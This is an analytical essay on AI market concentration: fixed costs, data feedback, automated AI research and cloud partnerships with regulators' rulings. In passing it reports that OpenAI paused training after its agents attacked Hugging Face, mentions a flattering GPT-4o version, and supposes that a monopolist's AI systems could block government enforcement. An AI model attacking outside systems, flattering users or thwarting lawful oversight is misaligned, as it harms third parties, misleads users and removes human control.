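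The same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) expect these economies of scope to be very large. A developer that already serves law firms can enter accounting for little more than the cost of fine-tuning.

New entrants also need scarce staff. Korinek and Vipra point out that skilled researchers want to work alongside other skilled researchers and with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. But a rich newcomer can afford this. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had released a model that reached the top three on a popular leaderboard.

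Goldstein and Salib reply that fixed costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. They put OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion, against perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users. If two companies each trained such a model and split the customers, total costs would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, about 17%. Customers might happily pay that much more for a choice of products. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and once looked like natural monopolies, but turned out to support competition.

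This reply shows that a second supplier adds little to total costs, but costs could still be subadditive. It also depends on what counts as a fixed cost. A developer has to pay for failed experiments, researchers' salaries and work on its next model, however few customers it has. If those brought fixed costs to $5 billion, a second company would raise total costs from $10 billion to $15 billion, or by 50%.

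### How many developers a market can hold

A model that goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot, who published it in 1838, gives a rough way to turn fixed costs into a number of firms. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it. Suppose customers spend a total of *S* a year, and every firm has the same running costs per unit and the same yearly fixed cost, *F*. With *N* firms, each has revenue of *S*/*N* and keeps a fraction 1/*N* of that after running costs, which leaves it *S*/*N*². New firms enter as long as this is more than *F*, so entry stops at

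*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

If customers spend $100 billion a year, the number of firms depends on fixed costs as follows.

| Yearly fixed cost per firm | Number of firms | Revenue per firm | Margin over running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 5 | $20 billion | 20% |
| $11 billion | 3 | $33 billion | 33% |
| $25 billion | 2 | $50 billion | 50% |

If competition for the best model raises each firm's fixed cost from $4 billion to $25 billion, three of the five firms have to leave. The remaining two raise their prices from 1.25 times their running costs to twice those costs. They make no extra profit, because the whole margin covers fixed costs.

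If fixed costs stay the same, a market has to become four times as large to hold twice as many firms. But fixed costs in AI are rising. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If all fixed costs rose at that rate while sales doubled every year, a market with room for five firms would have room for only four after about two and a half years. If sales tripled every year instead, it would have room for about 12% more firms each year. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will grow faster.

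John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) gives a reason to expect fixed costs to grow with the market. Sunk costs are those a firm can't recover if it leaves, such as spending on advertising or research. In some industries, technology determines these costs, and a bigger market attracts more firms. In others, firms choose how much to spend, and those that spend more attract customers. Suppose a hundred small AI developers share a market that then grows tenfold. One of them can now afford to build a much better model, because there are ten times as many sales to win. The others have to match its spending or lose their customers, so the extra revenue funds higher spending by each firm instead of supporting new entrants.

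In a simple version of Sutton's model, fixed cost rises as the power *β* of quality, and doubling quality doubles what customers will pay for the same amount of use. The number of firms then settles where

*N* + 1/*N* − 2 = *β*/2

The size of the market has dropped out of the equation. It makes no difference whether customers spend $100 billion or $10 trillion.

| Increase in fixed cost that doubles what customers will pay | *β* | Number of firms |
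|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | About 3 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | About 5 |
| 1 million times | 19.9 | About 12 |

Customers pay for finished work, which can depend on small improvements in how well a model predicts text. This suggests that AI belongs in the upper rows, although nobody has measured *β* for AI. If customers cared only about the model's prediction error, AI would belong in the bottom row, because halving that error takes about a million times more compute.

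The model also weakens one of Goldstein and Salib's main arguments, that training keeps getting cheaper. In the model, neither a general fall in the cost of quality nor the size of the market affects the number of firms, because firms respond by buying more quality. Fast followers are a better reason to expect more firms. Sutton's model assumes that a firm's quality depends only on its own spending. If others can soon copy what the leader has paid for, the leader has less reason to spend heavily, and the market can support more competitors.

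*How will OpenAI compete?*, by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, compares AI to the manufacture of computer chips and airliners. Both industries became concentrated without network effects, because each new generation of the product was harder and more expensive to make. The cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory used to double about every four years, and the number of companies at the cutting edge fell from dozens to one, Taiwan's TSMC. Large airliners come from Boeing and Airbus.

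Intense price competition can reduce the number of firms in an industry even faster than Cournot's model predicts. According to Korinek and Vipra, AI developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models. That is close to *Bertrand competition*, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals running costs. At that price, no firm can recover its fixed costs, so firms must either leave the market or make their products different. Many digital platforms lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few dominant companies. Today's price wars benefit customers, but they are weak evidence that the industry will continue to have many firms.

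Differences between products matter to the case against monopoly. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer Claude's personality to ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at mathematics and another at code. A company can charge more than its running costs if some customers prefer its product, and many customers may keep paying for two products.

### Whether user data makes a lead permanent

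Facebook is useful mainly because other people are on it. A product has a *network effect* when each new user makes it more valuable to the others, and this can leave a market with one dominant supplier. ChatGPT's network effect is weak because a user gains almost nothing directly when a stranger signs up.

AI could have a feedback loop in which more users produce more records of which answers worked, those records improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Narechania argued that the first product on the market gets this data before any competitor does.

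Goldstein and Salib argue that developers no longer depend on user data. Until late 2024, models improved mostly by learning from more human writing. Since OpenAI's o1 and o3, the most important method has been *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at hard problems and training strengthens the reasoning behind the successful ones. Developers need good problems and virtual environments that can check the answers, and they can build both without customers. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also considers fears of a data-driven monopoly overstated.

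The reply is strongest for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an AI that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. They doubt that this would count as user data, since the developer might be paying the person. But if millions of customers let an AI direct their repairs, its developer would collect the same experience and be paid for it.

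Something similar already happens in programming. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Training rewarded suggestions that programmers accepted and penalised those they rejected, and Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next step within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. A month earlier, Anthropic had changed its consumer terms to let it train on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it.

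So user data can matter, at least for AI agents that work inside other people's projects. But it may not favour a single company. Cursor was far smaller than OpenAI or Google, and got its data because programmers used its editor. Anthropic's change did not apply to business customers, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that corporate agreements usually prevent developers from training on customers' data. They think learning from use helped Google beat Microsoft in search. But Google had far more searches to learn from, and they see a much smaller gap in scale between the leading AI developers and open-weight models. They think coding is one of the likelier areas for learning from use to give a company a similar advantage.

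The advantage of having more data depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. Suppose each doubling of data removes 10% of a model's remaining errors. A developer with ten times as much data as its competitor then makes about 30% fewer errors, a real but surmountable advantage. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if the benefit of extra data falls fast enough, learning from data can even favour the company that is behind. Evans thinks a breakthrough in continuous learning, where a model keeps improving as people use it, could create the network effect that AI has so far lacked.

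### Market shares, prices and switching

OpenAI's early dominance did not last. At the end of 2023, its own products and Microsoft products built on its models took 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google was second with 7%, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. That spring, Anthropic told investors it expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the first.

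The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, counts developers because data on market shares is hard to obtain. The number working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the price of using a language model fell by nearly 80% after adjusting for quality. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and models usually held that position for only a few months. Even so, the OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

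Falling prices are only moderately good evidence of competition, because even a monopolist usually cuts its price when its costs fall. The price per *token*, the small unit of text that developers charge for, can also be misleading. AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a customer's total bill may rise even if the price per token falls.

Anthropic expected its first operating profit in the second quarter, about $559 million or roughly 5% of revenue, and a return to losses later in the year. These figures don't show how much it charges above its running costs, because much of its revenue pays for research and training. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that leading developers can never stop this spending without letting others catch up. They compare these developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer won a Nobel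 prize in 1979, but the company had spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980.

Some argue that open-weight models limit what leading AI companies can charge. MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. If the leading companies raised their prices much further, many customers would settle for a weaker model.

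The price ceiling set by open-weight models depends on the job, because a customer will pay at most the cheaper model's price plus the value of the better model's extra reliability. Suppose a job uses a million output tokens, which cost $1.15 on the cheaper model, and each failure wastes $50 of an engineer's time. If the cheaper model fails 10 percentage points more often, the better one is worth an extra $5, so its developer can charge up to $6.15. If the cheaper model fails 60 points more often, the developer can charge up to $31.15. Open-weight models therefore limit prices much more tightly for routine work than for difficult work.

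Spending suggests that many customers find the better models worth paying for. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. If both figures cover the same customers, closed models earn about six times as much per unit of use as open models.

Brookings explains this by lock-in. Businesses build software around one developer's *API*, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, and switching to another is costly and risky. When OpenAI changed access to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo think switching is easy, because a program sends text and gets text back, so a customer can change providers by editing a setting.

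Each view fits some customers. A company that uses a model to summarise emails can probably switch to another in an afternoon. Switching will be much harder for a company whose agents have access to its accounts, follow hundreds of instructions written for a particular model and have passed months of security tests. The OECD expects switching costs to rise as agents become more deeply integrated into companies' systems. But the better quality of closed models could also explain much of the revenue gap, since open-weight models lag furthest on private tests.

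Consumers don't seem very attached to any one chatbot. Evans reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of them paid and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Google and Meta were gaining users quickly by adding similar chatbots to products people already used. This kind of competition favours companies that already reach billions of people, even if their models are no better.

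### Market power and the power to dominate

Most of this evidence points to a market with a few large developers and many smaller ones. Rising fixed costs make it hard for many companies to stay at the frontier. But customers can switch developers, developers can copy each other, and their products differ, so it is also hard for any one company to keep all the customers. An oligopoly like this can overcharge people, but none of its members has a decisive strategic advantage as long as the others can offer customers and governments a comparable model.

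The number of companies affects prices and also how easily customers can replace a company that refuses to serve them. If one of five equally large developers cut off its customers, the other four would each need to produce 25% more to replace it. With only two developers, the other would have to double its output. Customers can switch software in a day, but building a data centre takes much longer. Without spare chips, even a developer with a minority of the market could therefore cause severe disruption by refusing service.

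A company can also be powerful without high profits. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy that grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times its present size. Four AI companies have automated 6% of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their margins to about 1%, like those of American grocery stores, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Apple and Google earn about that much now, and it would look modest in the larger economy. Most of the gains go to others, and wealth inequality may even fall.

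Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as immensely powerful. Each would spend $9.9 trillion a year, compared with roughly $7 trillion spent by the US federal government in 2025. Each would also run systems that did a large share of the world's work. A tax on profits would barely affect that power, because little of it would show up as profit.

The scenario may also be unstable. If the 1% margin must also cover training, each company can spend at most $100 billion a year on it. In Cournot's model, four companies with the same revenue would have 25% margins and could spend $2.5 trillion each. A company that found a way to charge more could therefore outspend the others many times over.

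Control of an essential product doesn't always bring control over the people who use it. Evans, following his old history professor, defines power as the ability to make people do something they don't want to do. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, but by that definition it has surprisingly little power over software companies, because it can't tell them what apps to build. An AI developer is in a stronger position because it can change its model's tendencies for every customer at once, whereas a chip runs whatever program its owner chooses.

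Korinek and Vipra consider the extreme case in which AI can do any job. The market for AI models would then be the entire economy, and they expect concentration in it to bring an unprecedented accumulation of power. But even a complete monopoly could not necessarily defy a government. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of America's oil, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the order to break it up. An AI monopolist could avoid a breakup if the government depended on its systems too heavily to act against it, or if those systems could stop the government from enforcing the order.

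## AI research automated inside one company

A developer could also pull ahead by using its AI systems to speed up its own research, even without winning its rivals' customers. If this happened before AI had automated the rest of the economy, competition among many automated industries would come too late to restrain that developer. This is the strongest challenge to the view that power will stay spread out, because rivals can't use discoveries that the leader's AI systems make in private.

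Epoch AI's argument that research is hard to automate applies less well to AI research than to medical science. In AI research, a failed idea wastes some computing time but rarely does other harm, so an AI that is often wrong can still be useful if it is occasionally brilliant. Few laws restrict who may do the work. AI developers also know the job well and have detailed records of it to train on. They have much to gain from automating it because they pay their researchers very high salaries.

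### The loop and the condition for it to accelerate

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The loop has four steps.

1. A developer trains a model that can do useful AI research and runs many copies of it on the chips it already has.
2. The copies find better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with less computation.
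3. With better algorithms, the same chips can run more copies, or copies of a more capable model.
4. The larger or more capable workforce looks for the next improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when AI is used to improve AI, progress accelerates only if research output rises faster than ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, contrary to what the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965.

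Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the first doubling takes a year. The doubled workforce would finish the second doubling in nine months if it requires 1.5 times as much work as the first, or in 18 months if it requires three times as much.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling | First five doublings | Progress |
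|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3 years | Speeds up |
| 2 times | 12 months | 5 years | Stays steady |
| 3 times | 18 months | 13 years | Slows down |

Epoch AI estimates that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort, but it doubts that effort alone is enough.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips could have far more ideas than it could test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments.

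How much a shortage of experiments slows research depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Epoch AI uses 0.7 as an example. At that value, if chips became 10% more expensive relative to researchers, a company would use only about 7% fewer chips per researcher, because researchers are a poor replacement for chips. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, no matter how much a company has of the other.

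The standard formula for research output, with *L* for researchers, *E* for experiments and *σ* for the elasticity, is

(½*L*ᵖ + ½*E*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The table assumes that researchers and experiments each start with half of the research budget, and that the amount of compute for experiments never changes.

| Number of researchers | Research output if elasticity is 0.7 | Research output if elasticity is 1 |
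|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

If researchers start with only a third of the budget, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 falls to 2.6 times. Epoch AI concludes that an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before it made software ten times more efficient.

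But the 0.7 elasticity comes from a study of how American manufacturers substitute between workers and machinery. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research and acknowledges that its evidence is weak. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research was inconclusive.

Even if a ceiling kept the loop far short of an explosion, one developer could gain a large enough lead to change the balance of power between companies. If its research ran 2.4 times as fast as its rivals', it would gain about 17 months on them in a year, assuming discoveries stayed equally hard and the rivals copied nothing.

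Better algorithms may also raise the ceiling on research output by making experiments cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 over seven years. At an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as many researchers multiply output by 2.4 if the price of experiments stays the same, by about 5 if it falls to a third, and by 10 if it falls to a tenth.

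Better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, by an amount that depends on how large the experiments must be. If small models are good enough for testing ideas, the reduction is large. But some improvements, such as the transformer, show their full value only at large scale, and a full-scale test occupies the same chips for just as long however good the algorithm is. AI researchers might make up for some of this by choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones sooner. Reducing the computing power per experiment probably weakens the bottleneck, but there is no good evidence that it removes it.

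The loop could also stall because AI improves some parts of research much more than others. If a program already runs at half the maximum speed of its chips, better code can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The Decoder describes a test in which six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, worked on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours. The AI models made only small contributions.

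AI agents may do best at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. A company could then develop far more efficient algorithms than its rivals without its models getting much better at running a factory or planning a military campaign.

### How much AI has sped up research

Anthropic measures its progress towards automated research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

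Anthropic based these figures on its own work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. They don't show how much faster research goes. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

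In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR gave a somewhat higher estimate in November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmarks to estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

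METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the causes add together, AI alone accounts for a rise to about 1.7 times the old pace, which is less than a doubling. METR made the estimate independently, but it used Anthropic's data, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

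Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. A company can do research twice as fast without meeting this condition. The researchers' estimates imply that making software 10% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.6 points, where one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They also assume that 10% more research effort eventually makes software about 10% more efficient. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% for one gain to produce another of the same size.

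The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9% for each point of Claude's score. The score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. At that rate, a 10% gain in efficiency leads to another of 5% or 6%, then one of about 3%, and so on until the gains die out. The total is roughly 23%, more than double the original gain.

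Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would weaken the feedback further. METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. But each extra point probably helps research more as models improve. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

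The 15% threshold compounds to about a ninefold rise in productivity over 16 points. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But that model was stronger than Opus 4.8, so their gain is spread over more than 16 points. The company's overall progress had also only about doubled. People can do many individual tasks much faster and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

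### Several companies running the loop at once

All the leading American developers are automating their research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each one's effective workforce, made up mostly of AI agents, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's AI use cost almost nothing in February and about $600 a day by late August. OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and they measure researchers' AI use, not how much faster they make discoveries. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measurements like its own. Without such measurements, outsiders can't tell which developer's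 research has sped up most.

Two identical companies running the same loop would stay the same number of weeks apart. In the earlier example, if the leader is seven weeks ahead, the median lead in Epoch AI's record of top models, its software after five doublings is 1.5% more efficient than the follower's if progress slows down, 10% if it stays steady, and 37% if it speeds up. If progress keeps speeding up, the leader's software is about three times as efficient after ten doublings, but those take almost four years.

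A difference in how well the companies' loops work would separate them sooner than a short head start would. If two companies start level, but each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last at one and twice as much at the other, then after three years the first has completed five doublings and the second three, making the first company's software four times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small gaps in technical skill could grow into large gaps in capability and power.

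Whether such a difference lasts depends partly on secrecy. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people know the details, so fewer can take them to a competitor. Companies can also keep the models that are best at research to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release.

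A company that withholds a model gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips. This matters most if Epoch AI is right that research progress is limited by the chips available for experiments. When no company has enough chips to run all the experiments its AI researchers could do, the company with the most chips makes the most progress, even if a rival has slightly better algorithms.

A gap between companies may also open because one of them pauses. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. When leads last about seven weeks, a pause of a few weeks can change who is ahead, and if automated research made progress much faster, each week of delay would put a company further behind. Developers that fear this have a reason not to pause unless their rivals do too.

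If the loop stalls for everyone at about the same level of efficiency, followers will reach that level weeks or months after the leader. Their software will then be nearly as good as the leader's, but the leader may already have used its lead to gain something harder to copy, such as long-term contracts for most of the available chips.

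## Consolidation through cloud partnerships, acquisitions and state-backed projects

Long-term chip contracts already tie some leading AI developers to a few much larger companies. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models largely in data centres owned by other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three also own stakes in the developers, sell their models and build competing ones. The number of independent developers may therefore be smaller than the number of companies, depending on who owns them and who could stop supplying them.

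### How a cloud partnership works

In a cloud partnership, a company that rents out computing power invests in an AI developer, which promises to spend much of the money renting the investor's computers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used confidential company documents to study three of these deals: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), calls the arrangement "circular spending".

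Circular spending makes an investment cheaper than it looks. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which spends $4 billion of it on the cloud company's computing services. If those services cost $2.4 billion to supply, the cloud company has paid a net $3.4 billion (5 − 4 + 2.4) for $5 billion worth of shares. It also keeps the data centres if the developer fails. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell that capacity or use it itself.

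The developer gets scarce computing power, often at a discount. In late 2023, developers without such a deal waited months to rent AI chips. That year, one cloud company in the study wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups.

The investor often gets a share of the developer's revenue, and sometimes a say in how it sells its models. According to the FTC, at least one contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a new model itself until the model was available on its partner's cloud. Partners also shared research methods, lent each other engineers and exchanged sales figures. One cloud company planned, with its partner's permission, to train its own models on the partner's outputs, a method called distillation.

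Leaving a cloud partner can be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google design AI chips that developers can rent only through their clouds, so a developer that leaves either cloud may have to rewrite software as well as move its data.

Without their cloud partnerships, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have been able to pay for frontier training. The partnerships made both developers dependent on larger companies, but also gave Google two strong competitors.

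### What Microsoft still holds in OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. By the end of 2024 it had invested more than $13 billion. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI add computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to the terms published in Microsoft (2026).

| Term | Before April 2026 | From April 2026 |
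|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for other companies' software only through Azure | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts confirm that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
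| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models | None |

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under the old terms, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology once such a system existed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying the company had traded exclusivity for certainty.

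OpenAI wanted to sell through clouds other than Microsoft's. In a leaked memo described in Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*, OpenAI's revenue chief wrote that the Microsoft partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers. But an unnamed source told The Irish Times that Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's sales, including those on competing clouds, until payments reach a cap. If a bank spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Amazon before then, Microsoft gets $20. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft's total revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026.

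The licence also lets Microsoft keep offering OpenAI's models if OpenAI collapses or refuses to serve somebody. In November 2023, after OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said his company had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on without OpenAI. Customers therefore have a second supplier, but its copies of the models have the same weaknesses. The licence may become less useful for research, because OpenAI now plans to stop sharing frontier research that Microsoft doesn't need for its products.

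### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon, one of Anthropic's two large cloud partners, invested $5 billion in the company in April 2026, on top of an earlier $8 billion. Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) reports that another $20 billion may follow if the partnership reaches commercial milestones. According to Amazon, Anthropic promised in return to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, it can expect about three dollars of sales for each dollar invested, though it has to pay for the data centres. Anthropic's 2023 commitment was $4 billion over five years, so its average yearly commitment has grown from $0.8 billion to more than $10 billion.

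Days after Amazon's investment, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation, and another $30 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web puts Google's earlier stake at about 14% and says a contract caps it at 15% and gives Google no votes, board seat or board observer. At a $350 billion valuation, $10 billion buys almost 3% of the company, which would take a 14% stake past the cap unless other investors had already diluted it or the terms had changed.

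Having two partners gives Anthropic some protection against either one. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reports that each will supply up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. If one withdrew, Anthropic would lose about half of this capacity, which would do serious damage, but the company would probably survive. It would have more trouble if both withdrew or both asked for the same concession.

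Amazon has also backed OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Index.vn reports that Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. An investor that funds both companies is not trying to make a single developer win, but it also gains less when one takes customers from the other.

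### Measuring concentration when developers share an owner

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. If five developers each have 20%, the index is

5 × 20² = 2,000

If one company controls two of them, the authorities treat the pair as one firm with 40%, and the index becomes

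40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. This merger would raise the index by 800 points, from 2,000 to 2,800. The number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, calculated as 10,000 divided by the index, would fall from 5 to about 3.6.

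Google doesn't control Anthropic, so treating them as one firm would exaggerate the connection. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a way to adjust the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for partial ownership. If Google wins a customer worth $100 in profit to either company from Anthropic, its 14% stake in Anthropic loses $14, so Google has slightly less reason to compete. Anthropic owns none of Google, so its incentive to compete doesn't change. If each company had a fifth of the market, the stake would add 0.14 × 20 × 20, or 56 points, to the index.

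| Ownership of five equal developers | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| One owns 14% of another, without votes | 2,056 | 4.9 |
| One controls another | 2,800 | 3.6 |
| Two separate pairs under common control | 3,600 | 2.8 |

By this measure, Google's known stake barely reduces competition. But the index is based only on sales, so it doesn't reflect developers' dependence on suppliers. If all five developers rented every chip from one cloud company, their index would still be 2,000, even though that company could shut them all down.

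Whether to count separate owners or separate data centres depends on the danger, since separate ownership restrains prices and separate data centres prevent one supplier from switching off the industry. A cloud company that can stop a developer's models can't retrain them to serve its own ends unless it also has access to their weights, and either the right to change them or the willingness to do so without it.

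### What the competition authorities decided

The FTC staff identified risks to watch in the three partnerships, including less computing power and talent for other developers, high switching costs, and cloud companies' access to confidential information about firms they compete with. The staff didn't say whether any of the partnerships broke the law. The commission voted to release the report in January 2025, but Commissioner Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Holyoak, disagreed with part of it in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). The report's confidential evidence ended in September 2024, before Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights.

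Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether each partnership amounted to a merger. It recognises three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's policy, and de facto control if it determines that policy in practice. Legal control usually means owning most of the votes. The CMA can investigate when an investor gains one of these levels of control or moves to a higher one, if the companies meet a size test.

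| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, no jurisdiction | UK sales and combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, no jurisdiction | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, no jurisdiction | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not gained de facto control |

PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI* reports that Anthropic's British sales did not exceed the £70 million threshold. Anthropic later expected to more than double its revenue in a single quarter, so its past sales were a poor guide to its importance.

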